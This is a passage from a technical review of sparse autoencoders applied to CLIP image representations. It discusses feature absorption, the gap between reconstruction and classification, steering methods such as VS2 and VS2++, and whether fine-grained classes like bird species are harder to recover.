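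TopK does not succeed in every setting. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) built activations with 768 dimensions and about 60 active features. They varied the total number of features from 3,072 to 12,288 and how unequal the features' frequencies were, which gave 16 settings. Most SAEs recovered features well when there were few of them and their frequencies were similar, but much worse when there were more features or the frequencies were less equal. Even with equal frequencies, the average cosine similarity between TopK's directions and the true ones fell from 0.98 with 3,072 features to 0.23 with 9,216. Crowding alone can't explain why TopK failed here, because the earlier experiment had more features per dimension, both in total and active at once.

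Choi and colleagues' method, which replaces the encoder with a separate optimisation for each input, recovered nearly all features in all 16 settings. This limits what one can conclude from p a². If the dictionary is wide enough, representing even a rare feature lowers the loss a little, and a good enough training method can find it. The data in these settings fit the method's assumptions, with features that occur independently along fixed directions.

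*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses more realistic artificial data, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and others form hierarchies in which a specific feature appears only with a more general one. The SAEs had 4,096 latents, so at least three quarters of the features could not have a latent of their own. The researchers used each latent as a yes-or-no detector for the feature closest to it and scored it by F1, which combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) with recall (the share of occurrences that are detected). The best SAE design averaged an F1 of about 0.88, while logistic-regression probes on the raw activations averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features.

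The probes had the advantage of labels, but their score shows that a linear classifier could detect those features from the activations almost perfectly. The SAE score can also overstate how well the SAE covers the features, because it is an average over latents and a feature that no latent matches does not lower it.

The design with the best F1, Matryoshka, had poor explained variance. Matching-pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to fit what the previous ones missed, had the best explained variance, but their latents were poor detectors. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features more tightly, the explained variance of these SAEs rose but their match with the true features got worse. They attribute this to overfitting, since a more flexible encoder can use accidental overlaps between features to improve reconstruction.

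A dictionary that is too narrow also tends to mix features that occur together, because one mixed latent can lower the squared error more than a latent for either feature alone. Stronger correlations between features raised the explained variance and slightly lowered F1. If a backbone represents gulls and water separately but gulls usually appear near water, a narrow SAE may learn a single latent for both.

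### Conditions for recovering the true features

Theoretical guarantees of recovery require strong assumptions. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed SAEs without an L1 penalty whose encoder and decoder share weights. They prove full recovery in the limit of extreme sparsity, where two features are almost never active together, if the dictionary is wide enough and all feature directions are at least 90 degrees apart. In general, latent values can be too small or zero.

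In one example, three features have directions 120° apart in a plane and values of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The dictionary contains all three directions exactly, but the encoder returns 0.3, 0 and 0. A better encoder would help only in part. Equal amounts of the three directions cancel out, so the values 0.4, 0.2 and 0 produce exactly the same activation as the true values. Because they are sparser, a method that looks for the sparsest explanation would return them instead.

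Shi and colleagues caution that the identifiability theorem they discuss (on when a method can find the true features) assumes as many latents as dimensions. This excludes superposition, which SAEs are meant to handle. They add that an SAE latent is a single direction with a variable strength, so it may not fit a feature that follows a curve.

A wider dictionary is not necessarily closer to the true list of features. Dorrell shows that under an L1 penalty and with enough latents, one optimal solution gives every training input its own latent. A single latent pointing in an input's direction can reconstruct that input as well as two active latents can, with a lower penalty. Widening a dictionary therefore tends to produce latents for narrower groups of inputs.

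### Feature splitting and absorption

Researchers call this tendency feature splitting. A small dictionary may have one latent for mathematics where a larger one has separate latents for algebra and geometry. Splitting can help a fine-grained classifier, as in the six-latent dictionary described earlier, where each species of gull and tern had its own latent.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a variant that is harder to notice. In an SAE for Google's language model Gemma-2-2B, one latent seemed to detect words that begin with S. It was inactive on "short", where a latent for that word was active instead. The direction of the "short" latent included a small component for the initial S, and the latent activated strongly enough to supply about as much of that component as the general latent normally did. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, because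 the specific latent has absorbed the general feature.

The effect also appeared in an experiment with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned one latent for each. When a specific feature could occur only together with a more general one, the latent for the general feature became inactive whenever the specific feature was present.

The sparsity constraint favours combining the two features in one latent. Suppose an image of a gull has a value of 2 for "gull" and 0.5 for the mark, with the two directions at right angles. Two separate latents would have values totalling 2.5. One latent pointing in the combined direction produces the same vector with a value of √(2² + 0.5²) ≈ 2.06, so its L1 penalty is lower. In a TopK SAE, it uses one of the k places instead of two.

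Combining the mark with the gull in one latent also lets the dictionary represent the mark at a higher L1 penalty. A separate latent for the mark no longer lowers the loss once λ reaches 1. Replacing the plain gull latent with the combined one on marked gulls removes an error of 0.25 and adds a penalty of only about 0.06λ, so it lowers the loss at any λ small enough for the gull latent itself to be active. The combined latent still needs a place in the dictionary, and how much it lowers the average loss is still proportional to how often marked gulls appear.

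If the dictionary has no latent for the mark, the general latent can still include part of it. Dorrell shows that if an optimal dictionary has a latent for dogs but none for labradors, the dog latent must include some of the labrador direction. A gull latent would likewise tilt towards the mark of one gull species. This adds the same average share of the mark to every gull's reconstruction, which lowers the squared error but doesn't help to tell the gulls apart.

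Whether absorption harms a classifier depends on the task and on how many latents the classifier uses. A combined latent for marked gulls helps identify the species, but counting gulls with only the general gull latent would miss the marked ones. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. SAEs with a low L0 tended to have latents with high precision and low recall, so an active latent was reliable evidence that a feature was present, but the feature could easily be present without activating the latent.

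### Locating a missing feature

If no single latent detects the mark, it may be spread over several. A probe trained on all the latents with labelled examples can test this. If the probe succeeds, the SAE has kept the mark and doesn't need retraining, but the classifier has to read more latents. Chanin and colleagues found this with words that begin with L, where one latent responded to the lower-case letter and another to the capital. A probe that read both did markedly better than a probe that read only one.

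Comparing directions is less reliable than probing here. Experimenters can train a probe for the mark on the raw activations and look for a decoder direction close to the probe's. But the combined gull latent above has a cosine similarity of only 0.24 with the mark's direction, so this search would miss it.

If the probe on all the latents fails too, the dictionary may still contain the mark in a latent that is not active when it should be. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) notes that researchers usually score recovery by cosine similarity, which measures only how closely two directions match, and describes inert latents that this score does not reveal. It traces one kind to TopK selection in poor dictionaries, and another to two features pointing in opposite directions when the encoder passes only positive values.

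One can test for an inactive latent by keeping the dictionary fixed and optimising the latent values for each input. Choi and colleagues did this for SAEs that had learned the directions of 3,072 artificial features well. It raised the correlation between the latent values and the true values from 0.86 to 0.95 for TopK, without activating more latents, and from 0.83 to 0.98 for an SAE with an L1 penalty. A larger k or a smaller λ can also activate more latents, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that a higher L0 improved recall and reduced precision.

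Neither a new encoder nor a larger k helps if the dictionary lacks the feature. For the TopK SAE that had failed to learn the directions of 12,288 features, optimising the latent values left the correlation at 0.023. Recovering such features requires a different dictionary, which may take more latents, a better training method, more training images that contain the feature or a loss that gives it more weight. Cui and colleagues gave larger weights in the loss to the parts of the activation that seemed to represent a single feature. This raised the interpretability scores of SAEs for a small language model by an average of 3.8 points, but they did not test whether it recovered rare features that a classifier needs.

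The choice of training data matters even for an SAE that reaches the optimum. Dorrell tested an SAE for the language model GPT-2 small against one of the conditions that any optimal dictionary must satisfy. No pair of latents violated the condition on the kind of English web text used to train the SAE, but some pairs did on French, German and computer code. A dictionary that is optimal for a general collection of photographs may likewise be poor for photographs of birds.

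## Measuring the gap in CLIP

Nobody has a list of CLIP's true features, as there is for artificial data, so Chatzoudis and colleagues looked for the gap indirectly (*Visual Sparse Steering*, posted June 2025, revised May 2026). They edited an image's vector in two ways and compared the gains in accuracy. One edit amplifies every latent that is active on the image, while the other uses class labels to decide what to amplify. If labels make the gain much larger, they argue, the SAE has learned features useful for classification, and the difficulty is picking them out.

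### Amplifying every active latent

Visual Sparse Steering (VS2), the edit without labels, is the amplification introduced earlier, applied to the class token x from the last layer of CLIP's image encoder. Before rescaling, it gives

x + α(x − b) + αe,

where e is the reconstruction error and α = λ(γ − 1) combines the amplification factor γ with the step size λ. The rescaling fixes the length, so only the direction can change. Dividing by 1 + α shows that the new direction is that of

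x − βb + βe, where β = α/(1 + α).

At the best setting for the smaller CLIP model on CIFAR-100, β is about 0.51, so VS2 subtracts about half of the SAE's offset b and adds about half of the SAE's error. The offset should be close to the dataset's average activation.

This formula treats all active latents equally. If the SAE reconstructed perfectly and b were zero, the formula would give (1 + α)x, which the rescaling would turn back into x, so the edit would have no effect. VS2's effect therefore comes entirely from b, which is the same for every image, and e, which is what the SAE failed to reconstruct. Chatzoudis and colleagues describe VS2 as steering away from the centroid, the average of the dataset.

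Moving away from the average can still improve a classifier. Subtracting βb lowers each class's score by an amount that depends on how well the class's text matches the average image. This is only roughly true, because CLIP normalises and projects the class token before comparing it with the class vectors, so its scores are not exactly linear in x. If CLIP gives "lawn mower" too high a score even for an average photograph, VS2 reduces that bias by about the same amount on every photograph.

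VS2 raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 63.96% to 68.08% for ViT-B/16, the larger of the two main CLIP models, and from 61.07% to 64.52% for the smaller, ViT-B/32. It also raised accuracy from 72.48% to 74.12% for a third, still larger model, ViT-L/14. The two main models gained less on the bird photographs and Tiny-ImageNet, between 0.9 and 1.8 percentage points.

Two baselines in the same study suggest that the offset accounts for most of the gain on CIFAR-100. ViT-B/16 scored 63.42% when Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced x with its plain reconstruction, x̂ = Dz + b, and 66.81% when they amplified the latents by 1.5 before reconstructing. The amplified reconstruction is 1.5Dz + b = 1.5(x̂ − b/3), so its direction differs from that of x̂ only because a third of b is subtracted. That subtraction raised accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with a gain of 4.1 points for VS2 as a whole. A more direct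 check would leave out the SAE and compute x − βb, with the true average of the dataset as b. Any accuracy that VS2 gains beyond this would have to come from the error term or from a difference between the SAE's offset and the true average.

The results for single classes fit more than one explanation. For ViT-B/32, accuracy rose from 55% to 80% on tractors, which CLIP had most often mistaken for lawn mowers, and from 35% to 58% on forests, which it had most often mistaken for pine trees. Chatzoudis and colleagues suggest that VS2 amplifies evidence in the image that separates the right class from its closest rival. But a fixed correction against "lawn mower" would also improve accuracy on tractors. Unlike amplification, it would make CLIP less likely to answer "lawn mower" for any image, including one of a lawn mower. Some classes did lose accuracy under VS2, and the researchers describe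 those losses as smaller than the largest gains but not negligible.

The choice of SAE hardly affected the result. Thirteen SAEs with 3,072 to 12,288 latents, 64 to 512 of them active at once, gave accuracies between 64.10% and 64.61% on CIFAR-100. An SAE trained on three datasets raised the accuracy of ViT-B/16 by 4.26 points, slightly more than the one trained only on CIFAR-100. If the gain depended on which features the SAE had found, the results would probably vary more.

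However, the steering vectors from different SAEs often pointed in very different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.14. The reported reconstruction errors are probably too small to explain this. The SAEs may instead have learned different offsets. If so, b only roughly matches the dataset's average, and VS2 steers "away from the average" only in a loose sense.

Steering more layers lowered accuracy. For ViT-B/16, it fell from 68.08% with only the last layer steered to 65.72% with the last two and 59.36% with the last three, which is below the accuracy of unedited CLIP. The researchers attribute the drop to disturbances that accumulate from layer to layer.

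The error term can also do harm, so Chatzoudis and colleagues tried using an image's FVU to decide whether to steer it. They applied the SAE trained on three datasets to images from other datasets and skipped the steering whenever the FVU exceeded a threshold. On several datasets this brought accuracy back to the level of unedited CLIP. It worked less well on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, where unedited CLIP scored 31.61%. The strictest threshold left 54% of the images steered, and accuracy was 30.39%, lower than the 30.76% from steering every image. Steering therefore lowered accuracy on the images with the lowest FVU and raised it slightly on the rest. Low reconstruction error on an image did not guarantee that the edit would preserve what the classifier needed. An SAE trained on EuroSAT itself raised accuracy to 34.65%, so VS2 can work on satellite images.

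### Steering with labelled neighbours

VS2++, the edit guided by labels, uses DINOv2 to find the 50 training images most similar to a test image, the query. It divides these neighbours into a positive group of one class and a negative group of the rest. It then subtracts the negative group's average latents from the positive group's, decodes the difference and adds it to the query's vector. If a latent for grass is equally active in both groups, it cancels out, while any latent that is more active in the positive group pushes the query towards the positive class.

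In one version, CLIP classifies each neighbour zero-shot, and the most frequent of these pseudo-labels defines the positive group. The oracle version uses the neighbours' true labels instead. On CIFAR-100, ViT-B/16 reached 79.14% with pseudo-labels and 85.40% with true labels, compared with 68.08% for VS2 and 63.96% for unedited CLIP.

Pseudo-labels can help even though CLIP often gets them wrong, because the most common label among a query's neighbours can still be right. Suppose the query is a tractor that CLIP labels a lawn mower, and all 50 neighbours are tractors. ViT-B/32 correctly labels 55% of the tractors in the test set. If it does about as well on the neighbours, most of them get the right label, and the query moves towards the tractors. This fails when the label CLIP most often gives to a class is wrong.

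Chatzoudis and colleagues conclude from the oracle's gain of 21.44 points that useful sparse features exist and that the main difficulty is selecting them. If so, new training methods would matter less for closing the reconstruction-task gap. But the conclusion follows only if the gain comes from selecting latents. It could also come from the labels, or from DINOv2, which may recognise similar images better than CLIP does.

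The study includes a control that helps decide between these explanations. It uses the same neighbours and groups but averages CLIP's own vectors, without an SAE. With this dense steering, ViT-B/16 reached 84.12% with true labels and 78.97% with pseudo-labels. Using the SAE added 1.28 points with true labels and 0.17 with pseudo-labels. On CIFAR-100's 10,000 test images, the 0.17-point difference is 17 images, too few to distinguish from chance. The 1.28-point difference is 128 images and may be a real benefit of the SAE, but dense steering alone provided 94% of the SAE version's gain with true labels. For ViT-B/32 with pseudo-labels, dense steering scored slightly higher than the SAE, at 77.22% to 77.11%. On Tiny-ImageNet with true labels, the same model scored about 7 points higher with dense steering than with the SAE.

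The algebra explains why the two methods behave so similarly. The steering vector for a single neighbour is (γ − 1)(x̂ − b). When VS2++ subtracts the average over the negative group from the average over the positive group, the offset b cancels, which leaves

v = (γ − 1)(mean of x̂ over positives − mean of x̂ over negatives).

Each x̂ is the original vector x plus an error e, so this equals

(γ − 1)[(mean x₊ − mean x₋) + (mean e₊ − mean e₋)],

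where the plus and minus signs mark the positive and negative groups. The first bracket is the direction that dense steering uses. VS2++ adds only the difference between two average errors, and errors that vary from image to image shrink when averaged. The SAE thus acts as a filter on the dense direction. VS2++ does give more weight to latents that distinguish the groups, but the labels and the subtraction supply that weighting, and they work just as well on ordinary CLIP vectors.

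The SAE still evidently preserved most of what separates the averages of the groups on CIFAR-100. If its reconstructions had lost the differences between the average tractor and the average lawn mower, VS2++ would have done much worse than dense steering. This result does not show that the SAE preserved what identifies each individual image.

Retrieval by itself also contributed a great deal. Another baseline replaces the query's vector with a weighted average of the query and its neighbours,

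αq + (1 − α)(w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …),

where q is the query's CLIP vector, the r's are those of its neighbours, each w measures how similar the neighbour is to the query, and α here sets the weight of the query. Neither labels nor latents appear in this formula, although Chatzoudis and colleagues list its results next to those of the oracle. It raised the accuracy of ViT-B/32 on CIFAR-100 from 61.07% to 76.43%, and that of ViT-B/16 from 63.96% to 69.78%. On Tiny-ImageNet the best value of α was zero, which means that the classifier did best when it ignored the query's own CLIP vector and read only those of the images that DINOv2 had found.

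### Does the oracle know the answer?

How much we can conclude from the oracle also depends on whether it uses the query's true class. Chatzoudis and colleagues describe the groups in two ways. When they describe the method, the positive neighbours are those whose pseudo-label matches the query's. When they describe the experiments, the positive neighbours are those with the most frequent pseudo-label, and the oracle replaces the pseudo-labels with the true labels "of the retrieved neighbors".

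If the most common true label among the neighbours determines which of them count as positive, the oracle doesn't use the query's class. It then resembles a nearest-neighbour classifier, an ordinary supervised method that assigns an image to the most common class among similar labelled images. A natural control would be to predict that class directly, without steering. But if neighbours count as positive when their true class matches the query's, the oracle uses the correct label of every test image before classifying it, so its accuracy would be an upper bound.

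The text and the results both fit the first reading better. In a separate experiment, the researchers did use the true class of each query. They took the ten images of each class that ViT-B/32 classified most confidently, averaged their latents and steered every query with the average for its true class. Accuracy reached 97.5% on CIFAR-100, compared with 81.95% for the same model with the VS2++ oracle, and 91.04% on the bird photographs, compared with 58.84%. An oracle that knew each query's class should have come closer to these figures, though the two procedures differ in other ways and VS2++ cannot steer towards a class that has no members among the neighbours. The oracle therefore probably did not use the query's label, but the published description leaves some doubt.

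The 97.5% score is weak evidence about which latents were active on the query, because the decoder directions came from ten other images. Adding a large enough multiple of the average tractor representation to that of a whale photograph would also make CLIP classify the photograph as a tractor. The experiment does confirm that the decoder can produce directions that point towards particular classes.

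### Choosing among the query's own latents

A cleaner test of whether selection is the difficulty would use only the latents that are already active on the query. Let A be the set of active latents, and let dᵢ be the decoder direction of latent i. For any subset S of A, the edited vector is

x + α × (sum of zᵢdᵢ over the latents i in S).

If S contains every active latent, this is VS2. An oracle would instead use the true label to choose the subset that most favours the right class over the other classes. For a photograph of a tractor, it might amplify the latents for the large rear wheels but not those for the grass. The baseline would amplify the same number of latents, but would choose those that contribute most to the reconstruction, without using labels. The difference in accuracy would measure the reconstruction-task gap within the query's own latents, without using neighbours or DINOv2.

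Such an oracle could easily make the SAE look better than it is. With 256 active latents there are 2²⁵⁶ possible subsets, and some may push an image towards the right class for reasons unrelated to what the latents represent. One safeguard is to also have the oracle choose subsets that push each image towards a random wrong class. If it succeeds almost as often as it does with the right class, the result depends more on the number of available subsets than on what the latents represent. This test also needs a dense control, such as letting the oracle choose from 256 principal components of the same CLIP vectors. The SAE would have an advantage only if its latents allowed better choices.

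A stricter version would select latents without using the labels of test images. Researchers could use training images to learn one fixed weight for each latent, then apply those weights to all test images. This would show whether a rule for selecting latents carries over to new images, which a separate oracle choice for each test image cannot show.

### Keeping only a class's most frequent latents

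Other experiments on CLIP remove latents instead of amplifying them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE called PatchSAE on ImageNet images. It has 49,152 latents and an L1 penalty, and it takes the output of the eleventh of ViT-B/16's twelve layers as input. It encodes all 196 image patches as well as the class token, so it can show where in an image a latent is active.

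Lim and colleagues use labelled training images to choose which latents to keep. For each class, they count how many patches in its training images activate each latent above 0.2. The k latents with the highest counts form the mask for that class. To apply a mask, they set all other latents to zero, decode the result, and run the rest of CLIP on it. They also test the reverse, removing the k latents with the highest counts and keeping the others.

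Lim and colleagues report that zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 64.82% with every latent kept, compared with 68.25% for unedited CLIP. With no latents kept, it was 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. Any SAE would give about the same result, because the decoder then returns the same vector for every image. The comparison between ways of choosing latents is more informative. Removing a class's most frequent latents lowered accuracy sharply, while removing the same number of random latents, or of latents that were frequent across the whole dataset, had little effect until the number became large.

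This suggests that information about a class is concentrated in latents that are frequent within it, but frequency is only a rough guide to usefulness. A latent for grass may be among the most frequent for both tractors and lawn mowers, and so not help to tell them apart. A latent for a rare detail that identifies the class may be left out because it isn't frequent enough.

Wang and colleagues used the same kind of mask in 2026 to compare six SAE designs on 11 datasets. In their own design, Sparsemax, the number of active latents varies with the input. The encoder computes a score sₘ for each latent, and the latent's value is

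max(sₘ − τ, 0),

with the threshold τ set for each input so that all the values sum to 1. If a few latents have much higher scores than the rest, only those stay active, whereas many similar scores leave many latents active. On ImageNet an average of 24 were active. Like PatchSAE, the SAEs had 49,152 latents and learned from ImageNet activations of ViT-B/16.

The researchers kept the 1, 5, 10 or 50 most frequent latents of each class, and then all 49,152. Accuracy usually rose as they went from 1 to 50. From 50 to all, it fell on 2 of the 11 datasets for Sparsemax and on 10 of the 11 for a TopK SAE with k = 32:

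| Dataset | Unedited CLIP | Sparsemax, 50 kept | Sparsemax, all kept | TopK, 50 kept | TopK, all kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTD (textures) | 44.8% | 50.2% | 44.0% | 46.4% | 35.9% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 38.6% | 47.8% | 32.4% | 47.0% | 32.7% |
| ImageNet | 67.3% | 59.9% | 65.1% | 56.1% | 48.0% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 47.9% | 39.3% | 42.3% | 36.9% | 31.0% |
| Caltech101 | 32.4% | 31.3% | 31.9% | 30.7% | 29.6% |
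| SUN397 (scenes) | 66.3% | 57.0% | 63.8% | 54.3% | 45.0% |
| UCF101 (actions) | 61.3% | 47.2% | 59.1% | 41.4% | 34.6% |
| Pets | 83.5% | 77.4% | 81.0% | 79.6% | 65.3% |
| Food101 | 83.2% | 69.5% | 80.0% | 57.9% | 55.0% |
| Aircraft | 23.1% | 10.9% | 19.5% | 9.2% | 7.6% |
| Cars | 32.0% | 13.2% | 27.2% | 6.9% | 8.8% |

The Caltech101 scores may be unreliable. Unedited CLIP reaches only 32.4%, while Chatzoudis and colleagues report 78.53% for the smaller ViT-B/32 on a dataset of the same name. The class names, prompts or labels may have differed, or there may have been an error.

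On textures and satellite images, accuracy fell for all six designs when the researchers kept every latent instead of 50. For TopK the drop was large, at 8 points on ImageNet and 14 on the pets. Wang and colleagues attribute such drops to noise, arguing that the frequent latents capture the clear visual patterns of a class and the rest make those patterns less distinct. If they are right, this is a direct example of the gap, because the additional latents help rebuild the activation but hurt classification.

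The masks may also have leaked information about the labels. Each mask belongs to one class, and neither group specifies which class's mask a test image receives. If every image gets the mask of its true class, a photograph of striped fabric would keep the latents common in striped fabrics and lose those that might have suggested another texture. This could explain why masked reconstructions outperform unedited CLIP on DTD (50.2% vs. 44.8%) and EuroSAT (47.8% vs. 38.6%).

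The results with a single latent support the same conclusion. A reconstruction from one latent can vary along only one direction in activation space, so if all images shared the same mask, CLIP would have little basis for telling many classes apart. But Sparsemax reached 34.8% on DTD with one latent per class, so the mask must have varied with the image according to some selection rule.

Leaked labels would also explain a drop in accuracy when all latents are kept instead of 50. As the masks grow, those of different classes overlap more, and with all 49,152 latents they are identical and carry no information about the label. Accuracy would then fall wherever losing this hint hurt more than the better reconstruction helped. For Sparsemax, the better reconstruction had the larger effect on 9 of the 11 datasets. Keeping all latents could help the TopK SAE less because its full reconstruction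 was poor, with 48.0% accuracy on ImageNet compared with 65.1% for Sparsemax.

The random and dataset-wide selections in the study by Lim and colleagues can't rule this out, because they hold the number of latents fixed but contain no information about any particular class. A better control would give each test image the mask of a randomly chosen wrong class and count how often CLIP then predicts that class. Alternatively, one could run every image through the masks of all classes and use CLIP's scores to choose among them, which needs no label at test time. If accuracy still peaked at 50 latents, the noise explanation would be much more convincing.

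### Same latents, different classifier

Lim and colleagues also provide evidence on selection that does not depend on masks. They compared CLIP with MaPLe, which adapts CLIP to a dataset by adding a few tokens to the inputs of the image and text encoders. MaPLe learns these tokens from a small number of labelled images and keeps CLIP's own weights frozen. If the adapted model classified better because it had begun to recognise new properties, the latents that are frequent in each class should have changed.

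Adaptation rarely changed which latents were highly active for a class. On Flowers102, a dataset of flower species, MaPLe raised accuracy on the classes it was trained on from 56.32% to 88.07%. By the researchers' measure, an average of 10.81 latents per class were highly active both before and after adaptation, and only 0.02 entered or left this group. Accuracy did not improve on flower classes that MaPLe was not trained on. Lim and colleagues conclude that adaptation mostly connects existing features to the right classes. EuroSAT was the main exception, where 6.9 latents per class stayed highly active and another 4.1 became so after adaptation.

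This is better evidence than the VS2++ oracle that useful features were already present, because no neighbours supply information about the query. It does not establish that the useful features are the frequent ones, because the count would miss a faint or rare latent that became slightly stronger and now separated two similar flowers. MaPLe also changes the text encoder, so part of the improvement may come from better class vectors rather than from any change in the image's latents.

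## Is the gap larger for fine-grained categories?

Birds have been the running example because they look like a hard case for an SAE. VS2 brought only small gains on bird photographs and on Tiny-ImageNet, and Chatzoudis and colleagues suggest that the right sparse features are harder to find when classes have a lot in common. Other results fit this claim fairly well when one general SAE serves many datasets. When each dataset has its own SAE, whether the gap is larger for fine-grained categories depends on the measure.

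### The argument and its premises

Classes within one category share most of their variance, so the differences between them must be small, local or rare. SAE training favours large and frequent features because these lower the loss most. An SAE should therefore lose these differences first, and replacing activations with reconstructions should reduce accuracy more on bird species than on everyday objects.

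Even within CIFAR-100, similar classes have similar representations. Chatzoudis and colleagues compared the class directions they decoded from each class's ten most confidently classified images. The mean cosine similarity between two classes was 0.23, but it was 0.84 for dolphins and whales and 0.91 for beetles and cockroaches. The squared distance between two directions of length 1 is 2(1 − cosine similarity), so it is 0.18 for beetles and cockroaches, little more than a tenth of the 1.54 for an average pair. Because they compared the directions after decoding, the SAE may have already removed some of the difference between the two insects.

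However, information that classes share does no harm if it is the same on every training image. An SAE trained only on birds can store what all birds have in common in its offset b and use its latents for the differences. Suppose the SAE in the gull and tern example is trained only on gulls. The coarse-class coordinate is then always +2, so b absorbs it. The mark's share of the variance rises only from 0.25/20.25 = 1.2% to 0.25/16.25 = 1.5%, because the background varies as much as before. If the background's variance is 0.1 instead of 16, the mark's share rises from 5.7% to 71%. A specialised SAE therefore helps most when the photographs differ in little besides the species. Each mark also appears more often in its training data, because none of the images are of tractors or forests.

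The differences that such an SAE learns may still be coarse. The latent for grey and white birds described earlier, from an SAE trained only on CUB-200, is active on most gulls and hardly ever on warblers, buntings or hummingbirds. It therefore separates groups of birds but does not distinguish between gull species. The offset is the same for every image, so it cannot represent features that only the gulls share.

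The size of a local cue's disadvantage depends on which activations the SAE encodes. Suppose a network averages the activations of 49 patches, and a mark has the value a in one patch and zero in the others. Its value in the averaged vector is a/49, so a latent for it lowers the squared error by a²/2,401. If the SAE instead encodes each patch separately, the mark has its full value in one patch out of 49, and the latent lowers the squared error by an average of a²/49 per patch. A latent for a background that fills every patch lowers the error by the same amount in both cases, so encoding patches separately makes the mark's disadvantage 49 times smaller.

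A backbone trained to identify species may represent the fine distinctions between them strongly, and a combination of common attributes can identify a species, so fine distinctions don't have to be faint or rare.

Even if an SAE loses the differences between fine-grained classes, accuracy may not fall. CLIP scores class 1 higher than class 2 roughly when (w₁ − w₂)·x is positive, where w₁ and w₂ are the class vectors. A reconstruction error e adds (w₁ − w₂)·e to this margin and changes which class scores higher only if it reverses the margin's sign. Dividing the margin by the length of w₁ − w₂ gives the distance from x to the boundary between the classes. Images of similar classes usually lie closer to that boundary, so an error of a given size changes more predictions, whether it comes from an SAE or is pure noise. A larger drop in accuracy on birds therefore does not by itself show a larger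 reconstruction-task gap.

### Three datasets with their own SAEs

Chatzoudis and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each of their three main datasets. The table gives their results in percentage points. "VS2" is the gain from amplifying every active latent, and "true labels" is the further gain from VS2++ when it uses the true labels of similar training images. "Reconstruction" is the change when x̂ replaces CLIP's vector. The last column compares VS2++ with dense steering, its counterpart without an SAE.

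| Model | Dataset | Unedited CLIP | VS2 | True labels | Reconstruction | VS2++ minus dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | CIFAR-100 | 63.96 | +4.12 | +17.32 | −0.54 | +1.28 |
| ViT-B/16 | Tiny-ImageNet | 61.08 | +1.84 | +18.63 | −6.24 | −2.52 |
| ViT-B/16 | CUB-200 | 55.06 | +1.08 | +5.77 | −3.63 | +0.40 |
| ViT-B/32 | CIFAR-100 | 61.07 | +3.45 | +17.43 | −2.85 | +0.10 |
| ViT-B/32 | Tiny-ImageNet | 56.64 | +1.50 | +15.13 | −20.31 | −7.11 |
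| ViT-B/32 | CUB-200 | 51.76 | +0.93 | +6.15 | −3.68 | +2.42 |

The gains from VS2 are in the order expected from the claim, with the smallest on birds. For the larger ViT-L/14, however, the gain is largest on birds, at 1.76 points, compared with 1.64 on CIFAR-100 and 0.94 on Tiny-ImageNet.

Results for six more datasets, each with its own SAE for ViT-B/32, support the claim better. VS2 gained 0.48 points on dishes, 1.11 on flowers and 2.82 on aircraft, compared with 2.42 on Caltech101, 3.01 on the scenes of SUN397 and 3.04 on satellite images. CLIP gets three quarters of the aircraft wrong, which leaves more errors to correct and may be why aircraft seem to be an exception. VS2 removed 1.9% to 3.8% of CLIP's errors on the four fine-grained datasets and 3.5% to 11.3% on the other five.

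This pattern is less clear evidence about the gap, because VS2 acts through the SAE's offset and error, not by selecting features. A better reconstruction doesn't reliably increase the gain either. On Tiny-ImageNet, an SAE shared by all three datasets had an FVU of about 0.44, higher (worse) than that of any specialised SAE. Yet with ViT-B/32, VS2 gained 3.09 points using the shared SAE, about twice its gain using the SAE trained on Tiny-ImageNet alone.

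True labels helped least on birds, which is evidence against a larger gap there. If reconstruction and classification disagreed most about birds, labels should have helped most on them. The method may explain this result. CUB-200 has about 30 training photographs per species, so at least 20 of the 50 neighbours must show a different species from the query, while CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class. When Chatzoudis and colleagues increased the number of neighbours from 10 to 100, accuracy rose on the two general datasets but stayed flat or fell slightly on birds.

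The order reverses again in the earlier experiment that steered each image with the average latents of its true class. ViT-B/32 gained 38 points over VS2 on birds, 33 on CIFAR-100 and 32 on Tiny-ImageNet. By this measure, birds have the most room for improvement, although the method uses each image's correct label.

Replacing the activations with their reconstructions tests the claim's prediction most directly. CIFAR-100 lost the least accuracy, as expected, but Tiny-ImageNet lost far more than the bird dataset. Both datasets have 200 classes, so the number of classes cannot explain the difference. The datasets stayed in the same order for both models when the researchers reconstructed the class token at every layer instead of only the last.

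One reconstruction result does fit the claim. The SAEs for ViT-B/16 had four times as many active latents as those for ViT-B/32. Their loss of accuracy was 81% smaller on CIFAR-100 and 69% smaller on Tiny-ImageNet, but barely smaller on birds. The dictionary may therefore lack the features that separate bird species, though this could be because the SAE was trained on too few bird images. The backbones also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having more active latents.

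The comparison with dense steering is more favourable to the SAE on birds. With CLIP's pseudo-labels, dense steering lowered accuracy by 1.11 points for ViT-B/16 and 3.87 for ViT-B/32, whereas VS2++ raised it by 1.96 and 1.05. VS2++ also did better with true labels, although its lead of 0.40 points for ViT-B/16 is only 23 of the 5,794 test photographs. The SAE's reconstructions therefore kept enough of the information that separates groups of bird species to steer at least as well as the original vectors, perhaps because they removed some noise. On Tiny-ImageNet with true labels, the SAE did worse than dense steering for both models.

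### One general SAE for many datasets

The test was harder for the six SAE designs that Wang and colleagues compared, because they were trained only on ImageNet. The scores reported here are those with every latent kept, so class masks could not leak labels into them. TopK reconstructions lost 73% of CLIP's accuracy on cars and 67% on aircraft, but 29% on ImageNet and 32% on SUN397. Sparsemax reconstructions lost 15% on cars, 16% on aircraft, and between 3% and 4% on ImageNet and SUN397.

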